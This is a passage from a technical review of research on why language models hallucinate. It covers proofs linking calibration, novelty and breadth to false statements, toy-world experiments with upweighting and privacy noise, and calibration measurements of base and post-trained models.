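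## Later proofs with prompts, abstentions and uncalibrated models

Kalai and Vempala's theorem describes a model that writes without a prompt and never says "I don't know". It also guarantees almost nothing for facts with few alternatives, such as birthdays. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a preprint from September 2025, Kalai and colleagues removed these restrictions with a new proof. A version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under the title "Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations".

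Other researchers have asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. Their proofs, which don't mention calibration, show that a model makes false statements if it tries to cover every true statement, or even if it says anything new.

### Turning a writer into a judge

The new proof rests on the idea that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. The proof divides a set of plausible texts into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. Errors include misspellings and wrong sums as well as hallucinations. As before, g is the model's distribution and p is the distribution of real text, which contains no errors. The model's error rate is g(E).

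Kalai and colleagues define a test called Is-It-Valid. For each question, a tester flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, she draws a valid text with probability proportional to its frequency in real text, and if it lands tails, she draws uniformly at random from E, the set of errors. The test-taker must say whether the text is valid. A test-taker who always gives the same answer will be wrong half the time.

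A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. It calls a text x valid if g(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. On tails, the tester draws any particular error with probability 1/|E|, so the model accepts a text when it is more likely to write it than she would be to draw it as a random error. The result is

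error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test questions the model gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. To define δ, let A be the set of texts above the threshold. Then δ = |g(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in real text. (In the earlier bounds, δ stood for the chance that the guarantee fails.)

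In the toy world of 1,000,000 factoids and 1,000 facts, there are 999,000 errors, so the threshold is just over one in a million. The four models of that world do as follows:

| Model | Test questions wrong | δ | Guaranteed share of false statements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Memoriser | 18.4% | 0.368 | none | 0% |
| Calibrated learner | 18.4% | 0 | 36.7% | 36.8% |
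| Uniform distribution | 50% | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The memoriser and the calibrated learner both get 18.4 percent of the test questions wrong. They accept the 632 facts they have seen but wrongly reject the other 368, which come up in 36.8 percent of the valid questions, and valid questions are half the test. The two learners differ only in δ. The memoriser always writes text above the threshold, while real text falls there only 63.2 percent of the time. This gap is the memoriser's δ, and it cancels the guarantee.

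### The proof

The model can fail the test in two ways, by accepting errors and by rejecting valid texts.

Each error that the model accepts comes up on the test with probability 1/(2|E|), since the coin must land tails and the tester must then pick that error. The model accepts an error only if its own probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, so it writes each accepted error with more than twice the probability that the error comes up on the test. When these probabilities are added up over all accepted errors, the model's probability of writing one of them is at least twice the share of questions it gets wrong by accepting errors.

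Now take the valid texts that the model rejects. Let B be the set of all texts at or below the threshold. Real text contains no errors, so all of p(B) comes from valid texts. By rejecting them, the model gets p(B)/2 of the questions wrong, and twice that is p(B). By the definition of δ, the model writes texts in B with a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors, so the model writes errors below the threshold with a probability of at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|.

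Adding the two parts gives the bound. The argument does not depend on chance or on facts being arbitrary, so the bound holds for every model and every error-free source of text. Showing which facts are hard to recognise requires a separate argument.

This generality lets Kalai and colleagues cover mistakes that the 2024 theorem excluded. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. No training data is missing here, since spelling follows a rule. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's mistake to a poor model, one that can't represent the right distinction or hasn't learned it. A model that fails to separate valid from invalid counts will do badly on the Is-It-Valid test, so the bound applies for the same reason as with birthdays.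 They treat problems that are too hard to compute, such as breaking a code, the same way.

### Why training tends to make δ small

The guarantee is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes it so. Developers train base models to minimise cross-entropy, which is the average log-loss on real text. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then scales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

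loss(s) = loss(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(s·g(A) + 1 − g(A))

At s = 1 the slope of this curve is g(A) − p(A), so the size of the slope is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s will lower the loss, which means training has not yet reached a minimum.

For example, suppose the training data for a model of the toy world contains 632 facts. The model writes one of these facts only 50 percent of the time, while new text states one of them 63.2 percent of the time. Multiplying their probabilities by 1.72, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, raises the model's rate to 63.2 percent and lowers its loss. Any model flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

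The calculus may not fully describe real training. The incentive is weak, since the 13-point gap in the example adds only about 0.05 bits per document to the loss. The loss in the formula is also an average over everything the source could produce, but training uses only a sample. On the training documents alone, a model that memorises them and repeats each fact as often as it appears has the lowest possible loss, yet its δ is 0.368. The argument therefore applies to models that have learned without memorising their training set.

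Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor can estimate δ by comparing the share of real samples above the threshold with the share of the model's own generations above it. The real samples need to be text that the model hasn't trained on. If the auditor used the training documents, both shares would be 100 percent for the memoriser, and its δ would appear to be zero.

A small δ is a much weaker property than completion calibration because it concerns only one threshold. A model of the toy world could state one fact half the time, divide 13.2 percent of its statements among the other 631 facts it has seen, and spread the remaining 36.8 percent over the unseen factoids. Its δ would be zero, since the total above the threshold is right. But it would state the first fact 500 times too often, and its miscalibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense would be 0.499. Their bound subtracts this number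 and guarantees nothing, whereas the new bound still guarantees that at least 36.7 percent of the model's statements are false. The conflict therefore also applies to models that are badly calibrated in most respects, provided they write unlikely texts about as often as people do.

### Prompts and "I don't know"

When a model responds to prompts, each prompt c has its own set of valid responses V_c and its own set of errors E_c. The proof is almost the same. The threshold becomes 1 divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by that same number of errors. The theorem assumes that prompts have the same frequencies in the training text as among the prompts that users type. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when the frequencies differ.

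To show that some facts are hard to recognise, they describe a world of arbitrary facts. Each prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, has a fixed set of possible answers. Exactly one is correct, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the answers to other prompts. Real text gives the correct answer with probability α_c and otherwise says "I don't know", which counts as valid. A singleton is now a prompt that the training data answers exactly once, ignoring any abstentions. With N training examples, any learned model satisfies, with probability at least 99 percent,

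error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Each birthday prompt has 364 possible errors, so the second term is about 0.005. With 100 million training examples, the third is about 0.015. If the singleton rate is 20 percent and δ is zero, at least 18 percent of the model's responses must be false. With only a million examples, this lower bound drops to under 8 percent, so a strong bound requires a large training set.

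Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. But they formally define the singleton rate as the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training examples, which can be far larger than the number of facts. Suppose the data gives 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's birthdays ten times each. Then 20 percent of the facts appear once, but the singleton rate is 20/820, or 2.4 percent. The illustration holds if "20 percent" means the share of birthday statements in the text, and if the error rate also weights each person by how often the question about their birthday comes up.

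The main step in the proof is to treat the answers a model never saw as if they were drawn at random after training, which is valid because the model can't depend on them. Say the trained model accepts 73 of the 365 dates as a stranger's birthday. It then has an 80 percent chance of rejecting the correct date, and on average it accepts 20 percent of the wrong ones. Since the test contains valid and invalid dates in equal numbers, the model gets half the questions about this stranger wrong. If it accepted 10 dates or 300, the two percentages would change but still add up to 100, so it would still be wrong half the time. These errors contribute half the missing mass to the failure rate. The reduction doubles that rate, which gives the whole missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates this quantity.

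The proof assumes that answers are independent across prompts, so lucky and unlucky cases largely cancel out. It can therefore avoid the loose bound from Markov's inequality that weakened the 2024 corollary. Independence is a stronger assumption than Kalai and Vempala needed. It seems reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but less so for what people who eat together had for lunch.

Training on text that contains "I don't know" teaches a model to abstain, but at the wrong times. Suppose writers give a certain person's birthday 90 percent of the time and say they don't know it the other 10 percent. A calibrated model whose training data didn't include the date will also abstain 10 percent of the time. It will spread the other 90 percent of its answers over all 365 dates, and almost all of those answers will be wrong. The model abstains too rarely because it copies the writers' rate of abstention,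 which reflects gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than gaps in its training data.

Kalai and colleagues also use this model to show that the bound is nearly tight. It memorises the answers it has seen, abstains at the rate found in real text, and otherwise guesses uniformly. It is calibrated at the threshold, and an efficient algorithm can produce it. For birthdays, its error rate is at most 364/365 of the singleton rate, plus 13/√N.

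For yes-or-no questions, the term |V|/|E| is at least 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, just as in the 2024 theorem. Kalai and colleagues treat them separately. If every prompt has exactly one valid response, and abstention isn't allowed, then with C choices

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest failure rate on the Is-It-Valid test that any model in the family can achieve with any threshold. With two choices, the error rate is at least opt. There is no δ in this formula, so giving up calibration doesn't help. A model that must pick an answer can't avoid errors by saying less. The trigram model that confuses "her mind" with "his mind" is an instance, with opt equal to one half.

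### Why only base models must hallucinate

In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. As a counterexample, the paper describes a model that never hallucinates, which anyone could build from a database of questions and answers and a calculator. The model answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums, such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

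The theorem implies that the program's δ must be large if real text contains answers to many questions outside the database. Suppose such questions make up 40 percent of all prompts, and writers answer 90 percent of them. The program always abstains on them, so it gives no probability to responses that make up 36 percent of real text. Its δ is therefore 0.36, and it would be a very poor predictor of text.

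Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and this inevitability depends on a small δ. A base model that memorised its training set would also escape the theorem, but it would fail at predicting new text. Post-training does not require the model to match real text, so a developer can let δ grow by teaching it to abstain. They think existing assistants still guess largely because tests give no credit for abstaining.

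The counterexample shows that a model can avoid all falsehoods, though it was not meant to be a useful assistant. It does not show how much a model must give up to avoid them.

### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied this trade-off without using probabilities. They define a language as any infinite set of strings, which one can think of as the set of all true statements. An adversary secretly chooses a language K from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each string, the learner outputs one of its own. It can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but nobody tells it whether its outputs belong to K. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are strings in K that it hasn't seen.

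In a simple case with numbers in place of sentences, the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The learner has seen every number from −5 to 40. If it continues with 41 and 42, it will be right whichever candidate is K.

But the learner can't reliably work out which candidate that is. If it settles on "the integers from −5 upwards", the adversary reveals −6. If it then settles on −6 as the starting point, the adversary reveals −7, and so on, so that K turns out to be the set of all integers and the learner keeps being wrong. If the learner at some stage refuses to name the current starting point, the adversary reveals nothing lower, so K does start there and the learner has failed to identify it. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language in this way is impossible in general.

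Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings, by contrast, is possible for every countable list of candidates. As new strings arrive, their algorithm narrows the set it generates from. Early on, the set may be too wide, and the algorithm then produces strings outside K, much as a model hallucinates. Later, it may generate from an ever smaller part of K. They compared this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, and left open whether an algorithm could avoid both problems.

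Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most collections of languages, no learner from a large class, which includes models that predict the next token, achieves both consistency and breadth. They replace the adversary with random samples from a distribution that covers all of the target language K. A learner is consistent if the probability that it can output anything outside the unseen part of K goes to zero as the sample grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen string in K goes to one.

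For example, if K contains all integers, breadth requires the learner to eventually be able to output −6, −7 and every lower number it hasn't seen, but if K starts at −5, consistency forbids all of them. The possible outputs of a learner that met both requirements would reveal K, and Gold showed that identifying K is impossible.

These definitions are strict. A learner lacks breadth if there is even one true string it can never produce, and it is inconsistent if it gives any probability to a false one. Most language models give at least a minute probability to every sequence of tokens, so they are inconsistent in this sense whatever their hallucination rate. Unlike the bounds of Kalai and Vempala, the theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong. But it holds however large the sample grows, because a finite sample always leaves out some of an infinite set of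 truths, whereas in the toy world of 1,000 facts the conflict disappears with enough data.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) finds the tension under all the formal definitions of breadth that earlier papers had proposed. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) loosens the demand for full breadth by measuring how much a learner covers, using density. In the example, a learner that outputs only positive integers covers about half of the integers, and one that outputs only powers of two covers practically none, although both are always right. Partial breadth is closer to what people want from an assistant, which needs to know a lot but not everything.

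None of these results involves calibration, but calibration implies breadth. If a calibrated model gave some fact zero probability, the average real frequency of all the statements it gave zero would also have to be zero, but the fact does appear in text. Breadth doesn't imply calibration, since a model can cover every fact and get all the frequencies wrong. Breadth is therefore the weaker condition, and it is enough to conflict with avoiding false statements.

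### Saying anything new

*Innovation* weakens the condition further. Das and Srivastava say that a model innovates if its innovation rate, the probability that it says something absent from its training data, is above zero. A model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, which is close to 1, under the same assumptions as their bound on the hallucination rate.

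The proof starts with any unseen factoid that the model might state. At most K of the |U| unseen factoids are facts, and all are equally likely to be among them, so this one is a fact with probability at most K/|U|. If it is not a fact, the model has given some probability to a falsehood, and its hallucination rate is above zero. In the toy world, K/|U| is 0.001, so a model that might say anything new has at least a 99.9 percent chance of having a hallucination rate above zero.

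That conclusion concerns only whether a model ever hallucinates. Das and Srivastava also prove that, at the same level of certainty, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. For the toy world's calibrated learner this is only 0.04 percent, so their other bound, which guarantees a rate of at least 33 percent with 99 percent certainty, matters more in practice.

They tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews, counted how many generated texts were new, and had people and four language models judge the results. For every judge, the failure rate closely tracked the rate of new texts. But the experiment is better evidence about nonsense than about hallucination, because the judges only had to say whether a text could be a review. They would reject a garbled sentence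 even if it stated nothing false, and accept a fluent review of a meal nobody ate.

### Calibration or novelty

Novelty is a more direct cause of false statements than calibration. Calibration forces a model to hallucinate only by making it say new things, which a calibrated model needn't do if its training data contains every fact. Das and Srivastava are right that giving up calibration doesn't protect a model from hallucinating unless it also stops saying new things.

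But their proof relies heavily on the assumption that all unseen factoids are equally likely. A model that has learned to compare numbers can constantly produce new statements without hallucinating. Novelty leads to falsehood only where the model can't tell new truths from new falsehoods, and the Is-It-Valid test measures this inability. A summary of Vempala's talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues gives the same explanation, that pretrained models must hallucinate on content they can't classify as valid or invalid.

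Calibration still explains why a base model makes new statements about arbitrary facts, whereas an innovation rate of 30 percent only describes that behaviour. Real text contains such statements, and training rewards the model for matching real text.

Information about falsehoods should help a learner distinguish them from truths, but the training text these theorems assume contains none. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth become compatible for every countable collection if the learner also receives examples labelled as invalid. For example, a label showing that −6 is not in K rules out the set of all integers. Every wrong candidate eventually conflicts with a labelled example, so the learner can go down the list until it reaches the right one. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could serve the same purpose, and Das and Srivastava likewise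 expect that feedback might reduce hallucination while a model continues to innovate. But learning that one date is not a stranger's birthday leaves 364 others, so a model without the right answer would still do better to abstain.

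## Experiments in artificial worlds where every fact is known

Nobody can measure completion calibration in ordinary text, because the true frequencies are unknown and each fact has too many wordings to add up their probabilities. Researchers therefore test the theory in small artificial worlds. They list every fact, decide how common each one is, and usually give each a single fixed wording. A program can then compute the probability of any statement and identify false statements by checking them against the list. The researchers can also change the singleton rate or the miscalibration and measure how hallucination changes.

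### A world of films

Miao and Kearns, of the University of Pennsylvania, ran the first systematic test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026. Their first world contains 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact consists of an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Any combination not among the 20,000 counts as false.

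To control the singleton rate, they drew each fact's number of copies from a probability distribution, then sampled 5,000 training examples from the enlarged list. Most of the useful variation came from the Pareto distribution, which can give a few facts very many copies. One setting gives a handful of films most of the copies, so few facts appear exactly once in the sample, while another spreads the copies more evenly and produces many singletons.

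The researchers trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the previous one alone, on each sample. They then had each model generate 5,000 statements and counted the false ones. The hallucination rate rose almost linearly with the singleton rate, from near zero to about 50 percent.

This agrees with the theorem, but some of the falsehoods have another cause. A bigram model chooses the year using only the genre, so it can attach the year of one science fiction film to another even if both films are in its training data. Miao and Kearns also tried models with longer memories, which hallucinated less, but the relationships between the three quantities stayed the same.

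Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with 10,000 invented biographies and models that predict each item from the one to four items before it. Models that used at least three previous items rarely produced anything new. Whenever any of the models produced something new, it was false, so the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were equal. Models with a long memory thus behaved much like the memoriser in the toy world. The straight line in the film world therefore describes models that keep recombining what they have seen, and a different model trained on the same data need not follow it.

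### Raising miscalibration on purpose

Models trained on data with fewer singletons were better calibrated. To separate miscalibration from the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns kept the training data fixed and altered the trained model. In a step they call upweighting, they picked some of the training examples and added one to the model's count for each link in those examples, as though the model had been trained on them once more. The singleton rate stays the same because they compute it from the original data.

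Upweighting 312 examples, about 6 percent of the training set, substantially raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect was strongest where singletons were common. Upweighting nearly all the examples returned miscalibration to its original level.

A small world shows why repetition works. Suppose real text states equally often that Ann had soup at the deli and that Bob had soup in the park. A bigram model trained on one copy of each fact starts with either name half the time and continues with "soup". Its next prediction doesn't depend on the name, so it ends at the deli or in the park with equal probability. Adding ten more copies of the fact about Ann to the training data makes the counts 11 to 1. The model then starts with Ann 11 times in 12 and, whichever name it started with, ends at the deli 11 times in 12.

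| Statement | Frequency in real text | Model before repetition | Model after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, soup, deli | 50% | 25% | 84.0% |
| Bob, soup, park | 50% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Ann, soup, park (false) | 0% | 25% | 7.6% |
| Bob, soup, deli (false) | 0% | 25% | 7.6% |

Before the repetition, the model has perfect completion calibration. It gives each of the four statements a probability of 25 percent, and their average frequency in real text is also 25 percent. Half of what it writes is false. After the repetition, only 15 percent is false, but its miscalibration rises from 0 to 0.49.

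Repetition strengthens every link in Ann's chain relative to the competing links, so the model usually follows that chain to its end. Bob's lunch then almost disappears from the output, even though it is just as common in real text. If Bob's lunch also gets ten extra copies, the counts are 11 to 11, the same ratio as before any copies were added, so upweighting everything has no effect.

Miao and Kearns give the same explanation in more general terms. Upweighting shifts probability towards statements that were already likely under the model and away from the many improbable ones, which include rare facts and plausible falsehoods that the model can't distinguish. They repeated randomly chosen examples but suspect that repeating only singletons would work better, because extra copies of a common fact are largely wasted. They also warn that a model might start mentioning the repeated facts unprompted,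 and compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

### Neural networks and invented people

Miao and Kearns then moved to neural networks, which they trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography uses randomly chosen templates to give a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. Like their study, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a similar invented population and controls how often each person appears. It makes the i-th person's frequency proportional to i^(−α). When α = 0, everyone appears equally often, and larger values concentrate the text on a few people.

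Miao and Kearns got their headline reduction in hallucination with T5, an older Google model. In a run with a singleton rate of about 28 percent, they trained the smallest version normally for two-thirds of the time and then repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while hallucination fell by roughly 40 percent.

They measured accuracy separately, by prompting the model for an attribute such as a person's birthday and checking its most likely answer. After the intervention, the error rate dipped slightly and then settled near its earlier level, while in the run without upweighting it kept falling slowly. The claim that the intervention doesn't compromise accuracy is therefore slightly overstated. The intervention didn't damage what the model could already recall, but the model missed some of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought.

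The timing had to be reversed for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the beginning reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. Repeating them at both points helped neither GPT-2 nor T5. Miao and Kearns think the difference probably comes from how the two architectures process text, but they did not test this. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so GPT-2's smaller reduction is more relevant to them. The increase in GPT-2's hallucination is also an early sign that deliberately repeating examples can backfire.

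### Miscalibration in the wrong direction

A stronger sign comes from work on privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training example can affect a model much, which makes it hard to extract one patient's records, for example. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. A number ε, called the privacy budget, measures the strength of the guarantee. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee and more noise.

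In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the bigram experiment in a world of 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places. They declared 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements true, trained the model on 200 samples, and compared two ways of distorting its counts.

The first was upweighting, with ten duplicates of each chosen example. It reduced hallucination modestly, and more upweighting didn't always reduce it further. This irregular pattern is unsurprising, since upweighting has to stop working once it covers every example. The small gain is more of a problem for Miao and Kearns, but the two worlds differ considerably. The new one has a twenty-fifth as many training examples, and 8 percent of all possible statements are true, which is a lot for a theory that assumes facts are rare. It seems fair to treat the halving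 in the film world as a favourable case.

Adding privacy noise had the opposite effect, and hallucination rose steadily with the amount of noise. To see why, suppose a food appears eight times in training, followed by five different places, and the other 20 places have a count of zero. Ramesh and colleagues add noise to every possible count and replace negative results with zero, so noise can only raise the count of a pair that never appeared. If the noise has an average size of 1, each of the 20 places gains half a count on average. That adds about ten false counts to the eight real ones, so about half the time the model names a place where nobody in the training data ate that food.

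Both interventions distort the model's probabilities, but in opposite directions. The comparison is exact in the toy world of 1,000 facts, where the calibrated learner assigns 36.8 percent of its probability to factoids absent from its training data.

| Change to the calibrated learner | Probability of unseen factoids | Miscalibration | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 30 points to facts seen in training | 6.8% | 0.30 | 6.8% |
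| No change | 36.8% | about 0 | 36.8% |
| Move 30 points to unseen factoids | 66.8% | 0.30 | 66.8% |

The top and bottom models are equally miscalibrated, but one makes almost ten times as many false statements as the other. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which sets only a minimum rate of false statements. That minimum is 6.8 percent for both models if we ignore the error terms.

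So a model that learned from incomplete data about arbitrary facts can avoid errors only if it departs from completion calibration by taking probability away from unseen statements. Das and Srivastava would predict this from their result that hallucination follows the innovation rate. A developer who knows only that her model is miscalibrated therefore can't tell whether it will hallucinate more or less than a calibrated one.

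### Noise in larger models

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the artificial world. They trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, and had it write articles on the same topics. An automated checker broke each generated article into claims and compared them with the original. For articles about AI, 37.7 percent of claims were correct without private training, 33.8 percent with a privacy budget of 16 and 31.6 percent with a budget of 8. The private models also spread their probabilities over more possible next tokens.

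Noise also stops a model from learning facts, so flatter probabilities may not explain the whole decline. Ramesh and colleagues showed this by teaching GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, a version that had already learned English could recall a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With a budget of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. There were only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but the failure at strict budgets is clear. A private model may therefore hallucinate both because it has learned fewer facts and because it spreads its guesses more widely. The bigram experiment can't completely separate these causes either, though there the researchers added noise only after the model had counted its facts.

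### New truths lost through repetition

The film and biography experiments count falsehoods, so a model that endlessly repeats a few facts scores very well. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) looked at what such a model might miss. They used real materials, so not every fact was known, but they controlled the singleton rate in much the same way. A singleton here is a combination of chemical elements that appears once in the training set. The model had to name a material from its elements, its properties and a partial description of its structure. The test materials had entered a public database only after the training data was collected.

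When models passed through the training data only once, training on more singletons led to more discoveries. Given 16 attempts at each material, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b found 21.3 percent of the materials after training without singletons and 27.8 percent after training only on singletons. In a related test on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, both right and wrong formulas became more common with more singletons.

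Uzunoglu and colleagues then repeated the last stage of training three or five times on the same examples. Calibration error now rose with the singleton rate, and more singletons no longer led to more discoveries. Repetition helped the models trained on few singletons and hurt those trained on many.

These models could discover things because chemistry has patterns. Uzunoglu and colleagues suppose that some unseen statements are promising candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected number of discoveries for every false candidate then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, that number is one. In Kalai and Vempala's world, by contrast, nearly every unseen statement is false, so a model that avoids unseen statements misses very few true ones.

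The experiment is weaker evidence about completion calibration than it might appear, because Uzunoglu and colleagues measured confidence calibration. When they calculated ECE, they took the model's confidence to be the share of its samples that gave the same formula. Repeated training also encourages memorisation, which could have damaged calibration and discovery separately. Still, the experiment gives a reason to count the true statements a model stops making when someone tries to reduce its false ones.

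### How far the results carry over

A developer can't use the film world to estimate the singleton rate in a collection of web pages, where the same fact appears in many forms and one fact often implies another. The developer also can't use the slope of the line in that world to predict a large model's hallucination rate, because even a slightly longer memory changed the result for models that only count words.

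Upweighting is also much simpler in a world of only arbitrary facts. Developers normally remove duplicates from training data to stop models from memorising it and help them handle new cases. Miao and Kearns suggest putting some duplicates back, but leave open whether this would harm a model's ability to learn rules, such as how to add 17 and 38 or count the letters in a word. Testing on their biographies could not reveal this harm, because no rule connects a name to a birthday.

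A bigram model of films must also always name a film, a director and a year. It can replace a false statement only with another statement, so the experiments measure what is lost when a model repeats familiar facts. They don't test the effect of saying "I don't know". An assistant that can abstain may be able to avoid the same falsehoods without constantly repeating familiar facts.

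## Measurements of trained models before and after post-training

Researchers can't measure completion calibration directly outside artificial worlds. In real models, they have instead measured several versions of confidence calibration, which take a model's confidence from the probability of an answer letter, agreement among sampled answers, P(True), or a number that the model prints. Base models usually do well on these tests, except when they have to print a number, and assistants are usually overconfident. It is less clear how these results relate to hallucination.

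### Lettered answers

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and from several other tests, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They took the probability a model assigned to each answer letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, however, the models' accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

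The result depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and adding twenty solved examples to the prompt didn't help. The new option requires a model to judge whether any of the other answers is right, rather than only compare them, which is closer to what it must do before it asserts something unprompted.

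Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own free-text answers using P(True). Without solved examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50 percent. With examples, they became reasonably calibrated, although the examples improved discrimination much less. For models of every size, answers written by smaller models were easier to judge. The researchers suggest that a model's own mistakes may lie close to its boundary between right and wrong, or that it may be overconfident about them.

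P(IK), the trained estimate of whether the model will answer correctly, worked well on the kind of question used to train it. After training on trivia, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. The results on other tasks were mixed:

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
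|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The wider training covered four tasks, including these three. In arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia could already separate the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, but its probabilities were far off. In story completion, it could barely separate them or give accurate probabilities. An assistant that abstained based on such an estimate would therefore need training on a wide range of questions.

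Kadavath and colleagues looked only briefly at post-training, testing models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses of the kind people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated on the lettered tests, but a simple adjustment largely fixed the problem. The adjustment raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, a model that gave one option 95 percent and split the rest evenly among three others would give that option about 63 percent. The same temperature worked on three different tests. The adjustment never changes which option ranks highest, so the model's answers stay the same. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

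### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known measurement appeared a year later in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It shows two calibration plots for part of MMLU, again using the probabilities of the letters A to D. The ECE printed on the base model's plot is 0.007, so confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average. After reinforcement learning, the ECE was 0.074. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still cited this report in September 2026 for the general claim that post-training hurts calibration.

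The plots are also often cited as evidence that calibration conflicts with avoiding false statements. Kalai and Vempala expected post-training to reduce both hallucination and calibration, and GPT-4 appeared to fit this expectation. OpenAI reported that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that after post-training it did much better but was less calibrated.

This is weak evidence for the conflict, though, because choosing among four letters is very different from writing freely. The right answer is always among the options, so the model can't invent a name or a date, and it can't abstain. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no guarantee for questions with so few alternatives. The plots also measure confidence calibration rather than completion calibration, which is what the theorem concerns.

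A model can be both calibrated and accurate on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in its exams. If post-training had made GPT-4 more truthful at the expense of its calibration, the post-trained version should have done better. And if a temperature adjustment could repair GPT-4's calibration, as it did for Anthropic's models, it would do so without changing the model's answers.

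TruthfulQA tests popular falsehoods, which a base model may repeat because people often write them. The theorem assumes training data without errors and concerns facts that the data leaves out. The improvement on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't show whether post-training reduces the errors the theorem covers. Post-training might well teach a model to avoid repeating old sayings and urban myths without making it any less likely to invent a stranger's birthday.

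A drop of seven points is also small compared with differences between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing materials. Among answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96 percent, 93 percent were right. At a similar level of confidence, only 55 percent of GPT-3.5's answers were right. The paper called the calibration of longer text an open area of research.

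### Confidence in a meaning

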